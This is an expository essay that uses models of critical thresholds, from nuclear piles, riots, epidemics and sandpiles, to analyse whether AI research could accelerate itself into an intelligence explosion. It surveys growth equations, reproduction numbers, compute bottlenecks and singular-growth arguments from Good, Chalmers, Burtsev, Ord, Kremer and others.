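*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) uses the atomic pile in a reply to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who had objected that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a pile too small to sustain a reaction. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical" in the same way, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical, so one idea may grow into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly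 subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

Turing called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and said it was not meant as a convincing argument. Neutrons are all alike and physicists can count them, but ideas differ enormously in value. A mind that responded to every idea with two worse ones would have an R of 2 but make no progress. Turing was also writing about ideas within one mind, whereas Good's argument is about machines designing better machines, so its reproduction number would have to count improvements to AI.

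Fermi's atomic pile went supercritical without being damaged eight years before Turing wrote that a disturbance in a large enough pile would very likely grow until it destroyed the pile. A supercritical machine need not run out of control either, but Fermi's team had installed safety rods before it needed them.

### A crowd in a square

Unlike uranium nuclei, people watch each other and change their minds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

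If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them end up rioting. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, that brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on up to the last person. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one person, because nobody else would join after seeing only one rioter. That change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

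Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and the second on a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

The first crowd is fragile because each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so R is 1 and a single gap stops the chain. If the square instead held two people with each threshold from 0 to 49, the number of rioters would go from 2 to 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 100. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would make no difference to this crowd.

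Real people are also less exact than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the original work included no empirical test, and they rebuilt the model so that people sometimes join early, hold back or drop out. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining at each step, so the riot can easily get past the gap. A little randomness in individuals made the group's outcome more predictable, especially in larger groups. It could also start a riot in a crowd with too few instigators.

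### People who respond to the danger

In Granovetter's model, people react to one another, but their thresholds stay fixed. In an epidemic, people can change the threshold. If everyone halves their contacts, a disease has to be twice as infectious to reach an R of 1.

In a standard model without such caution, a disease with an R of 3 at the start keeps growing until only a third of the population has yet to catch it. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people cut their contacts as deaths rise. In one case they modelled ten million people who halve their risk of infection when deaths reach 50 a day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,

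R = 3 / (1 + deaths per day / 50)

so R is 1 when there are 100 deaths a day. If deaths rise above 100, people become more careful and R falls below 1. If deaths fall below 100, people relax and R rises above 1. The epidemic levels off while most people can still catch the disease, and deaths continue for a long time.

The researchers then compared the model with COVID-19 deaths and Google's data on people's movements in 17 US states. In most of them, people had started to move around more before deaths peaked, which the model did not predict. When they added fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks, the model reproduced the observed pattern. This makes the explanation plausible, but they added these features after seeing the data and offered the new version only as a proof of concept.

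In *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, Manrubia and Zanette (2021) simulated ten million people with different tolerances for risk. Everyone became more careful as infections rose, and each person relaxed after being exposed without falling ill. Although nobody coordinated them, infections came in successively smaller waves and the average R moved towards 1. Without these reactions, there was always a single wave. The most daring people also tended to catch the disease first, which left a more cautious group still at risk.

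Manrubia and Zanette suggest that this could explain why R stayed near 1 around the world after the first few waves of COVID-19. But any epidemic that lasts a long time without exploding must have an average R close to 1, whatever keeps it there, so the observation only weakly supports their explanation.

In these models, adaptation slows the process because its growth frightens people. In AI research, adaptation can slow progress or speed it up, since a better model may bring stricter rules as well as more money. Adaptation can therefore move a system towards its threshold or away from it.

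### Systems that drive themselves to a threshold

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to a critical point by themselves and stay there, which they called *self-organised criticality*. Their best-known model is a simplified sandpile on a grid. Grains fall one at a time, and any square that collects four grains topples, passing one to each of its neighbours, which may then topple too. While the pile is low, avalanches are small and sand builds up, until the pile is high enough for large avalanches to carry sand off the edge. The pile settles where each toppling causes about one more on average, so one extra grain may do nothing or set off an avalanche across most of the grid.

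This property would be unsettling in an economy or a research field, because a large upheaval would not need a large cause. Bak thought the idea might explain why unpredictable upheavals interrupt human history. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) treats this as the boldest and most speculative version of the theory. The narrower claim is that some systems in nature tune themselves to a critical point. Computer models confirm that this can happen. Watkins and colleagues found "no unambiguous, unquestioned evidence" beyond those models, though they thought research was getting closer to supporting the claim.

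Much of the supposed evidence consists of *power laws*, in which events have no typical size and larger ones become rarer at a steady rate. Solar flares seem to follow one. But many other processes produce power laws, and Watkins and colleagues stress that a system can have avalanches without being critical or self-organised.

Self-organised criticality also requires pressure to build much more slowly than it is released, as when grains of sand fall one at a time between avalanches. AI research does not clearly meet this condition, because a new model can attract money and staff within months.

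## When AI research would begin to accelerate itself

The case for expecting AI development to have a reproduction number above 1 goes back to I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

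In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies the step needed to conclude that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. If people built the machine, it is no better than the best that people can build, so a better designer can improve on it. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to the one after it.

Chalmers also splits the argument into three premises. Each holds only if no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities.

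1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. A software copy of a human brain would be about as clever as the original, and a more exact copy would be no cleverer. Machine learning, by contrast, is a method that people can usually improve once it has worked.

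Chalmers's third premise depends on a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents would do best to attack this thesis, and an example shows why. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. But the gains might instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, even though every machine could still design a better one, as Good's argument requires.

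Good's argument also leaves out how long each design would take. A machine might take a month to design its successor, and the successor might take a year to design the next machine because the easy improvements have already been made. Chalmers avoids this problem by assuming that such machines will run on much faster hardware than brains do.

Chalmers accepts that shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects the gains to grow, if anything. He argues that small differences in ability can make large differences to results. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But comparing two people at one moment doesn't show whether a mind slightly better than Turing's would have found the next advance easier or harder than Turing found the first.

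The argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability, provided that more of that ability brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Programming is a plausible candidate. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as doing science or winning wars, rose with it, and Chalmers leaves open whether they would.

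### The growth equation

Economists have a standard model of research that puts numbers on the size and timing of the steps. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. The simplest equation for self-improving software is

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here the constant k stands for outside inputs, such as chips and money. If p is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes less time than the last if p is above 1, and more time if p is below 1.

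The value of p comes from two features of research. With N researchers at work, the model is

dA/dt = k·N^λ·A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size always takes the same time to double A. If β is 1, each doubling takes that team twice as long as the one before.

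Now suppose that AI systems do the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so N grows in proportion to A. Replacing N with A gives dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β), and therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. This would be *self-sustaining acceleration*: AI progress would keep speeding up even if the outside supply of people, chips and money stopped growing.

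Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. That is 0.87 times as long if λ − β is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long if it is −0.2. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 5.8 years when λ − β is 0.2, ten years when it is zero and 20 years when it is −0.2.

Nothing dramatic happens at the threshold itself. Ten doublings take 9.7 years if λ − β is 0.01 and 10.3 years if it is −0.01, a difference that nobody could detect in real data. In this respect the threshold resembles a reproduction number passing through 1, and not the fold, where the old stable state disappears. (With p above 1, the equation also has A reaching infinity at a finite date, which is a separate matter.)

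Papers use different notation for this threshold. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, use r for λ/β, while others use r for the exponent p. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Anyone who mistook the 1.5 for the exponent would expect each doubling to take 0.71 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

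The ratio λ/β is the number of doublings in software quality that one doubling of research effort eventually brings. If better software in turn supplies the research effort, one doubling leads to λ/β more, so the ratio acts as a reproduction number, R. Even when R is 0.5, the feedback doubles the long-run growth rate, because it multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − R), the same sum that gave the size of an outbreak. But that growth lasts only while outside investment keeps growing, much as measles with an R below 1 lasts only while travellers keep bringing it in.

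### A threshold in the research process

The growth equation treats λ and β as constants and assumes that an improvement helps with research at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. The paper, published in September, defines a reproduction number for AI development:

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research. Only a share, χ (chi), of that gain reaches the next system after testing, training and release. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, since it uses up one of the easier ideas. If ability is measured on a logarithmic scale and there is no delay, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R is again λ/β.

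Suppose that a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, that the company achieves half of this gain, and that further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 3 × 0.5 / 2, or 0.75. If the company finds a quicker way to check AI-written code and achieves 80% of the gain, R rises to 1.2, and the company crosses the threshold with the same AI it had before.

This is why Burtsev places the threshold in the research process rather than at any level of intelligence. The process can also reach the threshold while people are still involved. A company whose staff check AI's work efficiently can have a high χ, while a fully automatic system can have a low one if most of its output fails its tests.

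The speed of progress does not show which side of the threshold a company is on. Doubling the budget may make improvements arrive twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so R can stay at 0.8. Progress can also be very slow above the threshold. With the starting values in Burtsev's scenarios and an R of 1.05, the effect of a small extra improvement would take about 170 years to double.

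Delay also limits the speed, as it did in Fermi's pile. The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however many researchers there are. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect needs at least 1.9 years to double. Halving the length of the cycle would halve that minimum.

### Crossing together, or only for a while

Because AI companies learn from one another, an improvement at one can lead to improvements at others. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads on average to 0.8 further improvements there and 0.3 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. An inspector who measured only the feedback within each company would find both below the threshold and miss that together they exceed it.

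Burtsev compares three hypothetical arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories keep most improvements to themselves. In the second, laboratories share freely but put in 20% less effort than his reference level. In the third, rival blocs put in 20% more effort but pass on improvements slowly. The blocs reach human-level AI soonest, after 9.0 years. The open laboratories get from human-level AI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with about 4.4 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories. These numbers all depend on invented values, but they illustrate how a policy that slows research could also strengthen the feedback.

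A research field can also cross the threshold and later fall back below it. If an approach to AI has a limit, progress gets harder near that limit, σ grows without bound, and R eventually falls below 1. The acceleration then stops, but the field keeps the better AI it has already developed. A new approach can move the limit outward and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev ran this version of the model with several strengths of feedback:

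| Gain (a) | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never reaches 1, but feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before human-level AI arrives, and the wait is about 12 years instead of 72. So the timing can change a great deal without R ever going far above 1.

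None of the dates in the table is a forecast. Burtsev took the 24 years in the first row from expert surveys. Nobody has measured the strengths of feedback directly, so he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour. The 72 years also depend on where he put the two milestones. On a scale where the limit of the current approach is 1, he placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Moving superintelligence to 0.7 would cut the 72 years to 32, even without any feedback.

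### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which would run more AI systems doing research, and these would improve the software again. Companies can also sell what AI produces and spend the money on more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

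They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. These are technological feedback from one sector to another and economic feedback from higher output to more research funding. Growth could therefore become explosive even if software research could not sustain an explosion alone, just as neither of the two laboratories could.

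In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. This suggests that surprisingly little automation in other sectors could be enough to cause runaway growth. But the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to reach that point, and many sceptics doubt that AI will reach it.

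### Harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that lack enough support. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. A summary of the paper cites rapidly falling returns on spending in drug and agricultural research, and adds that even a slow decline becomes substantial over many rounds of self-improvement. If the first round brings a 10% gain and each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before, the total improvement levels off at about sevenfold.

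Drug research shows that β can be large, but not that β would exceed λ in AI research. A new drug doesn't add to the supply of researchers, so drug companies had to pay for every extra scientist as research became harder. Better AI software supplies extra AI researchers on the same chips, and this feedback might offset the growing difficulty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises a report by Eth and Davidson, uses data on AI to estimate λ/β. The ratio is above 1 if software quality has doubled more often than research effort has, and the summary concludes that it probably has. If so, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

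The comparison needs a good measure of research effort, and Ho and Whitfill explain why nobody has one. Researchers often count papers or staff in a single field, but ideas move between fields. For example, language models commonly use a design feature called residual connections, and much of the inspiration for it came from image recognition research. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who did that work. Including academic researchers would probably make research effort appear to have grown more slowly, and so raise the estimate of λ/β. Other flaws could push the estimate either way, and the published ranges run from below 1 to above it.

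Thorstad's evidence therefore does not show that AI progress could not amplify itself at all, but he is arguing against a more ambitious claim, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A λ slightly above β would not produce that, as the ten doublings in 9.7 years show. Someone could reasonably accept that AI research will accelerate itself and still agree with Thorstad about the explosion.

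### Chips for experiments

An AI system that thinks of a thousand new training methods in a day still needs chips to find out which of them work. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better, economists would call chips and researchers *substitutes*. If no amount of cleverness can replace the experiments, chips and researchers are *complements*, and progress can go no faster than the supply of chips allows. Software alone would then not produce an explosion, whatever the value of λ/β.

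Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements. Ho and Whitfill report that the answer depended on an assumption about how large experiments need to be. The two look like substitutes if small experiments are informative enough, but like very strong complements if experiments have to be about as large as the training runs for the most advanced models.

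Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, where extra AI researchers help but a fixed stock of chips limits how much. They guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and a third on staff, and infer that researchers contribute about a third of total research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises total effort by only 26%, and progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 3, which is higher than any of their estimates.

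Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past and could go on doing so. The same chips would then run more and more experiments, and each new model would take less time to train. This is a good answer if small experiments are enough, but it is much weaker if the only convincing test of an idea is a training run that uses most of the company's chips, because the company can do only one such run at a time, however efficient its algorithms are.

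The disagreement is largely about whether a method that works in a small model also works in a large one, which researchers can test. Ho and Whitfill propose trying the same algorithms at different scales, and randomly assigning researchers computing budgets to see how much the budget affects what they discover. The most informative tests would need as many chips as a leading AI company has, which few outsiders can afford.

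Even with plentiful chips, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. With enough AI researchers, the growth equation gives almost any amount of progress in five minutes, which Ho and Whitfill consider implausible. Burtsev's development cycle is one way to build these delays into a model.

### Work that only people can do

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters to discuss automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

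Some pictured AI taking over more and more of the work, so that research goes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast as people could manage alone. Others thought AI might take over the work in the same way, but that progress might then gradually stop because each further improvement requires too many resources.

Many sceptics had in mind Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If AI did 90% of AI research instantly while people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast, and better AI could not speed it up further until it took over some of that last 10%. This one-time speedup would be enormous, but for progress to keep accelerating, the share of work left to people would have to keep shrinking.

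The human share of AI research may not shrink, because the work itself can change. At each stage, researchers may find that further progress requires something new that AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the expanding pie. AI research could then move very fast while people remain central to it.

The usual reply to the bottleneck objection is that faster research will soon automate the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough, but that condition is far from certain. The tasks that AI has taken over so far may be the easiest to describe and check, in which case rapid progress on them is a poor guide to progress on the rest.

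New evidence may not bring the two sides together. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist could blame bad software tools that someone would soon fix. Toner and colleagues think it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

Even if AI took over all of AI research, it might not be good at much else. Some people at the workshop thought it obvious that such systems would have a broad range of abilities. Others expected them to need large amounts of new data, and much trial and error, before they could run a factory or develop a medicine. Chalmers left the same question open about programming and other abilities. If the second group is right, the acceleration inside AI companies would affect everyone else only after a delay, which might give governments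 time to respond.

### Does AI have to understand itself?

Unlike Burtsev's threshold, the one proposed in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) depends on a particular ability. The paper begins with a problem that von Neumann studied in the 1940s. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but living things have had descendants more complex than they were. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a "critical size" can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". His conclusion is much closer to the modern claim about AI than the remark that Ulam remembered.

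Von Neumann linked the critical size to self-reproduction and designed a machine that could reproduce itself. The machine carries a description of itself on a tape. One part copies the tape, another follows it to build a new machine, and a controller puts the copy into the new machine. If a random change to the tape is useful, later generations inherit it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for AI is *introspection*, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain and simulate its own code. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited time, judges the result and rewrites its code accordingly. They conjecture that, within their formal model, only systems built this way can keep modifying themselves.

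Zhang and colleagues conclude that current AI falls short and has only "quasi-introspection". They cite experiments in which language models revised their own answers. The models stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes got worse.

The conjecture covers only a system that modifies itself without outside help, so it is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which calls introspection "the critical threshold for recursive self-improvement". AI companies provide such help, since their staff can inspect a model that cannot inspect itself, test its ideas on real tasks, and use it to build a different model. The experiments on self-revision leave out the feedback that a company would provide.

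Introspection is not enough for improvement either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a system's changes to itself help depends on how it judges them, and the paper includes a proof that no general method can always tell whether a change is an improvement. Kleene's theorem also applies to very simple programs, such as a single line of code that prints an exact copy of itself and never improves.

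Evolution is evidence that improvement does not require self-understanding. It produced human brains through random changes and natural selection, from ancestors that understood nothing about their own design. Introspection might still make AI research more efficient, for instance by helping a model find its own faults before people do. In Burtsev's terms, that would raise a or χ and so bring the threshold closer, but a company could achieve the same effect by testing its models faster or buying better tools.

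## Growth faster than exponential, in theory and in history

When p is above 1, software quality in the growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years, 1,000 after 0.999 years and infinity after one year. *Singular growth* is growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held forever.

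Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field expects real AI progress to reach infinity at a finite date. An equation that reaches infinity can still describe the years before that date well, just as an exponential curve describes bacterial growth well until the bacteria fill the dish. Ord finds that AI progress would need more than the growth equation suggests to head towards infinity even for a while.

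### Between exponential and infinite

Let dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is any rule that sets the speed of progress at each level of A. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity:

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite, provided f(A) stays positive as A grows. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the doublings take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to one unit.

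Any power of A above 1 passes this test, even A^1.001, so the growth equation makes it look as though all growth faster than exponential must be singular. Ord gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A·log A

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially, which means that A squares itself every 0.69 units of time. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, while an exponential process with the same first step goes to 4, 8, 16 and 32. A eventually exceeds every exponential, but it stays finite at every date because its doubling times add up to infinity even as they shrink. The first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units, and the hundredth takes about 0.01.

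AI research could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological "singularity", preferred this equation because it avoids infinity. But it describes a very narrow case, since squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time. Ord also accepts that growth could easily be slower than the equation predicts if ideas become harder to find.

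The example is more useful for interpreting data than for forecasting. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential, and someone using the growth equation would conclude that the measure was going to reach infinity in a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it never would. The test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so applying it to a finite run of data requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

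### Improvements that arrive in steps

The equations so far also leave out the generation time, the delay before one improvement in AI can help produce the next.

Suppose the gains from dA/dt = A² arrive once a year, so that each year A increases by its own square. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The continuous version became infinite after one year, but this one is finite after any number of years, because each year adds a finite amount.

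Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to infinity. Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but the growth is not singular because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the steps take about 101 years in total, and A is infinite by the end of that time.

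The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems took over the research behind this, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers, who would then need half as long for the next one. A first doubling that took two years would lead to a second in one year and a third in half a year. The total is

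2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so computing speed would be infinite at the end of year 4.

This requires every doubling to take the same amount of research. If each one took twice as much research as the last, the faster researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. Ord points out that improving chips has needed more and more labour and money.

The example also needs doublings that take less than a second, then less than a millionth of a second. Any minimum generation time removes the singularity. With a minimum of one month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month.

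| End of year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 512 |
| 6 | – | about 1 billion | 8,192 |

Speeds in the table are multiples of the starting speed. Removing the infinity makes the growth exponential again, but it can still be extremely fast. Its speed depends heavily on the minimum.

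Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times in AI can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops are very short, such as an AI agent rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the gains from a better scaffold are limited if the model stays the same. Improving the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops considerably before reaching a step that cannot go any faster.

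A falling doubling time does not imply a falling generation time. In the yearly example, A doubled in the first year, tripled in the second and grew sevenfold in the third, so its doubling time was falling towards zero while its generation time stayed at a year. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would be useful even to people who consider infinity irrelevant, because generation times also limit slower kinds of growth.

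### When the measure causes the infinity

A measure can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the share of tasks done correctly goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Both measures describe a system becoming perfectly reliable at one kind of work.

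Ord applies this to a popular measure of AI progress, the research group METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in the test. It could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks exponential. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds have grown exponentially. Singular growth, in which a quantity reaches infinity at some date, is harder to create or remove by changing the scale, because the quantity's logarithm also reaches infinity at that date. Someone who says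 that AI progress has become "faster than exponential" therefore needs to say what they are measuring and on what scale.

In the growth equation, A stands for AI labour, so an infinite A would mean unlimited labour, not unlimited intelligence. Ord doubts that unlimited labour would be enough for tasks with no clear way to check the answer, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks where checking is easy.

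### From one steady rate to another

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first people do the research and A doubles at a steady rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, A again doubles at a steady but much faster rate. Finally A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

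Several things could set the ceiling. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and some other design may be far better than the best possible neural network. Training data leave out a great deal, including most knowledge that people never put into words. Intelligence also has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. An explosion might therefore stop well short of the all-knowing machine that some discussions assume, and two explosions might stop at different levels.

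If a steady rate of progress counts as a regime, this path goes from a slow regime to a fast one. It need not cross a critical threshold, because the growth rate could rise a little with each task AI took over. The fast regime also might not last if the ceiling were low.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. Suppose AI gave research a one-off tenfold speed-up, with no runaway feedback. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace. By the old standard, a company six months behind the leader would be five years behind, and a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating technology 20 years out of date. Institutions could still fail to keep up, as in rate-induced tipping.

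### Infinity on a Friday

Several researchers have used equations of this kind to model a feedback loop in human population growth. In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the population, and their best value for k as about 1. When k is 1, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction.

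If k is exactly 1, the population multiplied by the number of years left until the date is always the same. One can check this against the figures compiled by Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*:

| Year | Population (millions) | Years left | Population × years left (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 545 | 377 | 205 |
| 1750 | 720 | 277 | 199 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 177 | 212 |
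| 1950 | 2,516 | 77 | 194 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 37 | 197 |

The last column barely changes over 340 years, even though the population grew tenfold. This holds even for 1990, 30 years after von Foerster's team published. To stay on the curve after 1990, the population would have had to reach 25 billion in late 2018 and 200 billion in late 2025. It was a little over eight billion when the date passed.

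Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer data against the same equation and shows the population leaving the curve around 2000. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The curve required growth of only 1.7% in 1968, so the population had been getting ahead of it, but by 1990 it required 2.7%. The population therefore still agreed with the prediction for about 25 years after its growth began to slow.

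*End of the world in 2026?* criticises the equation for leaving out limits on resources. Such limits must matter eventually, but they do not explain this slowdown very well, because most people were becoming richer at the time. Kremer's explanation is that people with higher incomes have fewer children.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had no economic explanation for their curve, and Kremer supplied one. His model assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everybody can use an invention once it exists, at no extra cost to the inventor. Better technology allows the same land to feed more people, and through most of history this led to larger populations rather than higher living standards. The larger population then had more ideas. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional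 to the population, which gives the equation dA/dt = A² again.

In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This relation accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact before about 1500. The larger regions, which could support more people from the start, had faster technological progress, as the theory predicts. This second test is valuable because it doesn't depend on the world totals.

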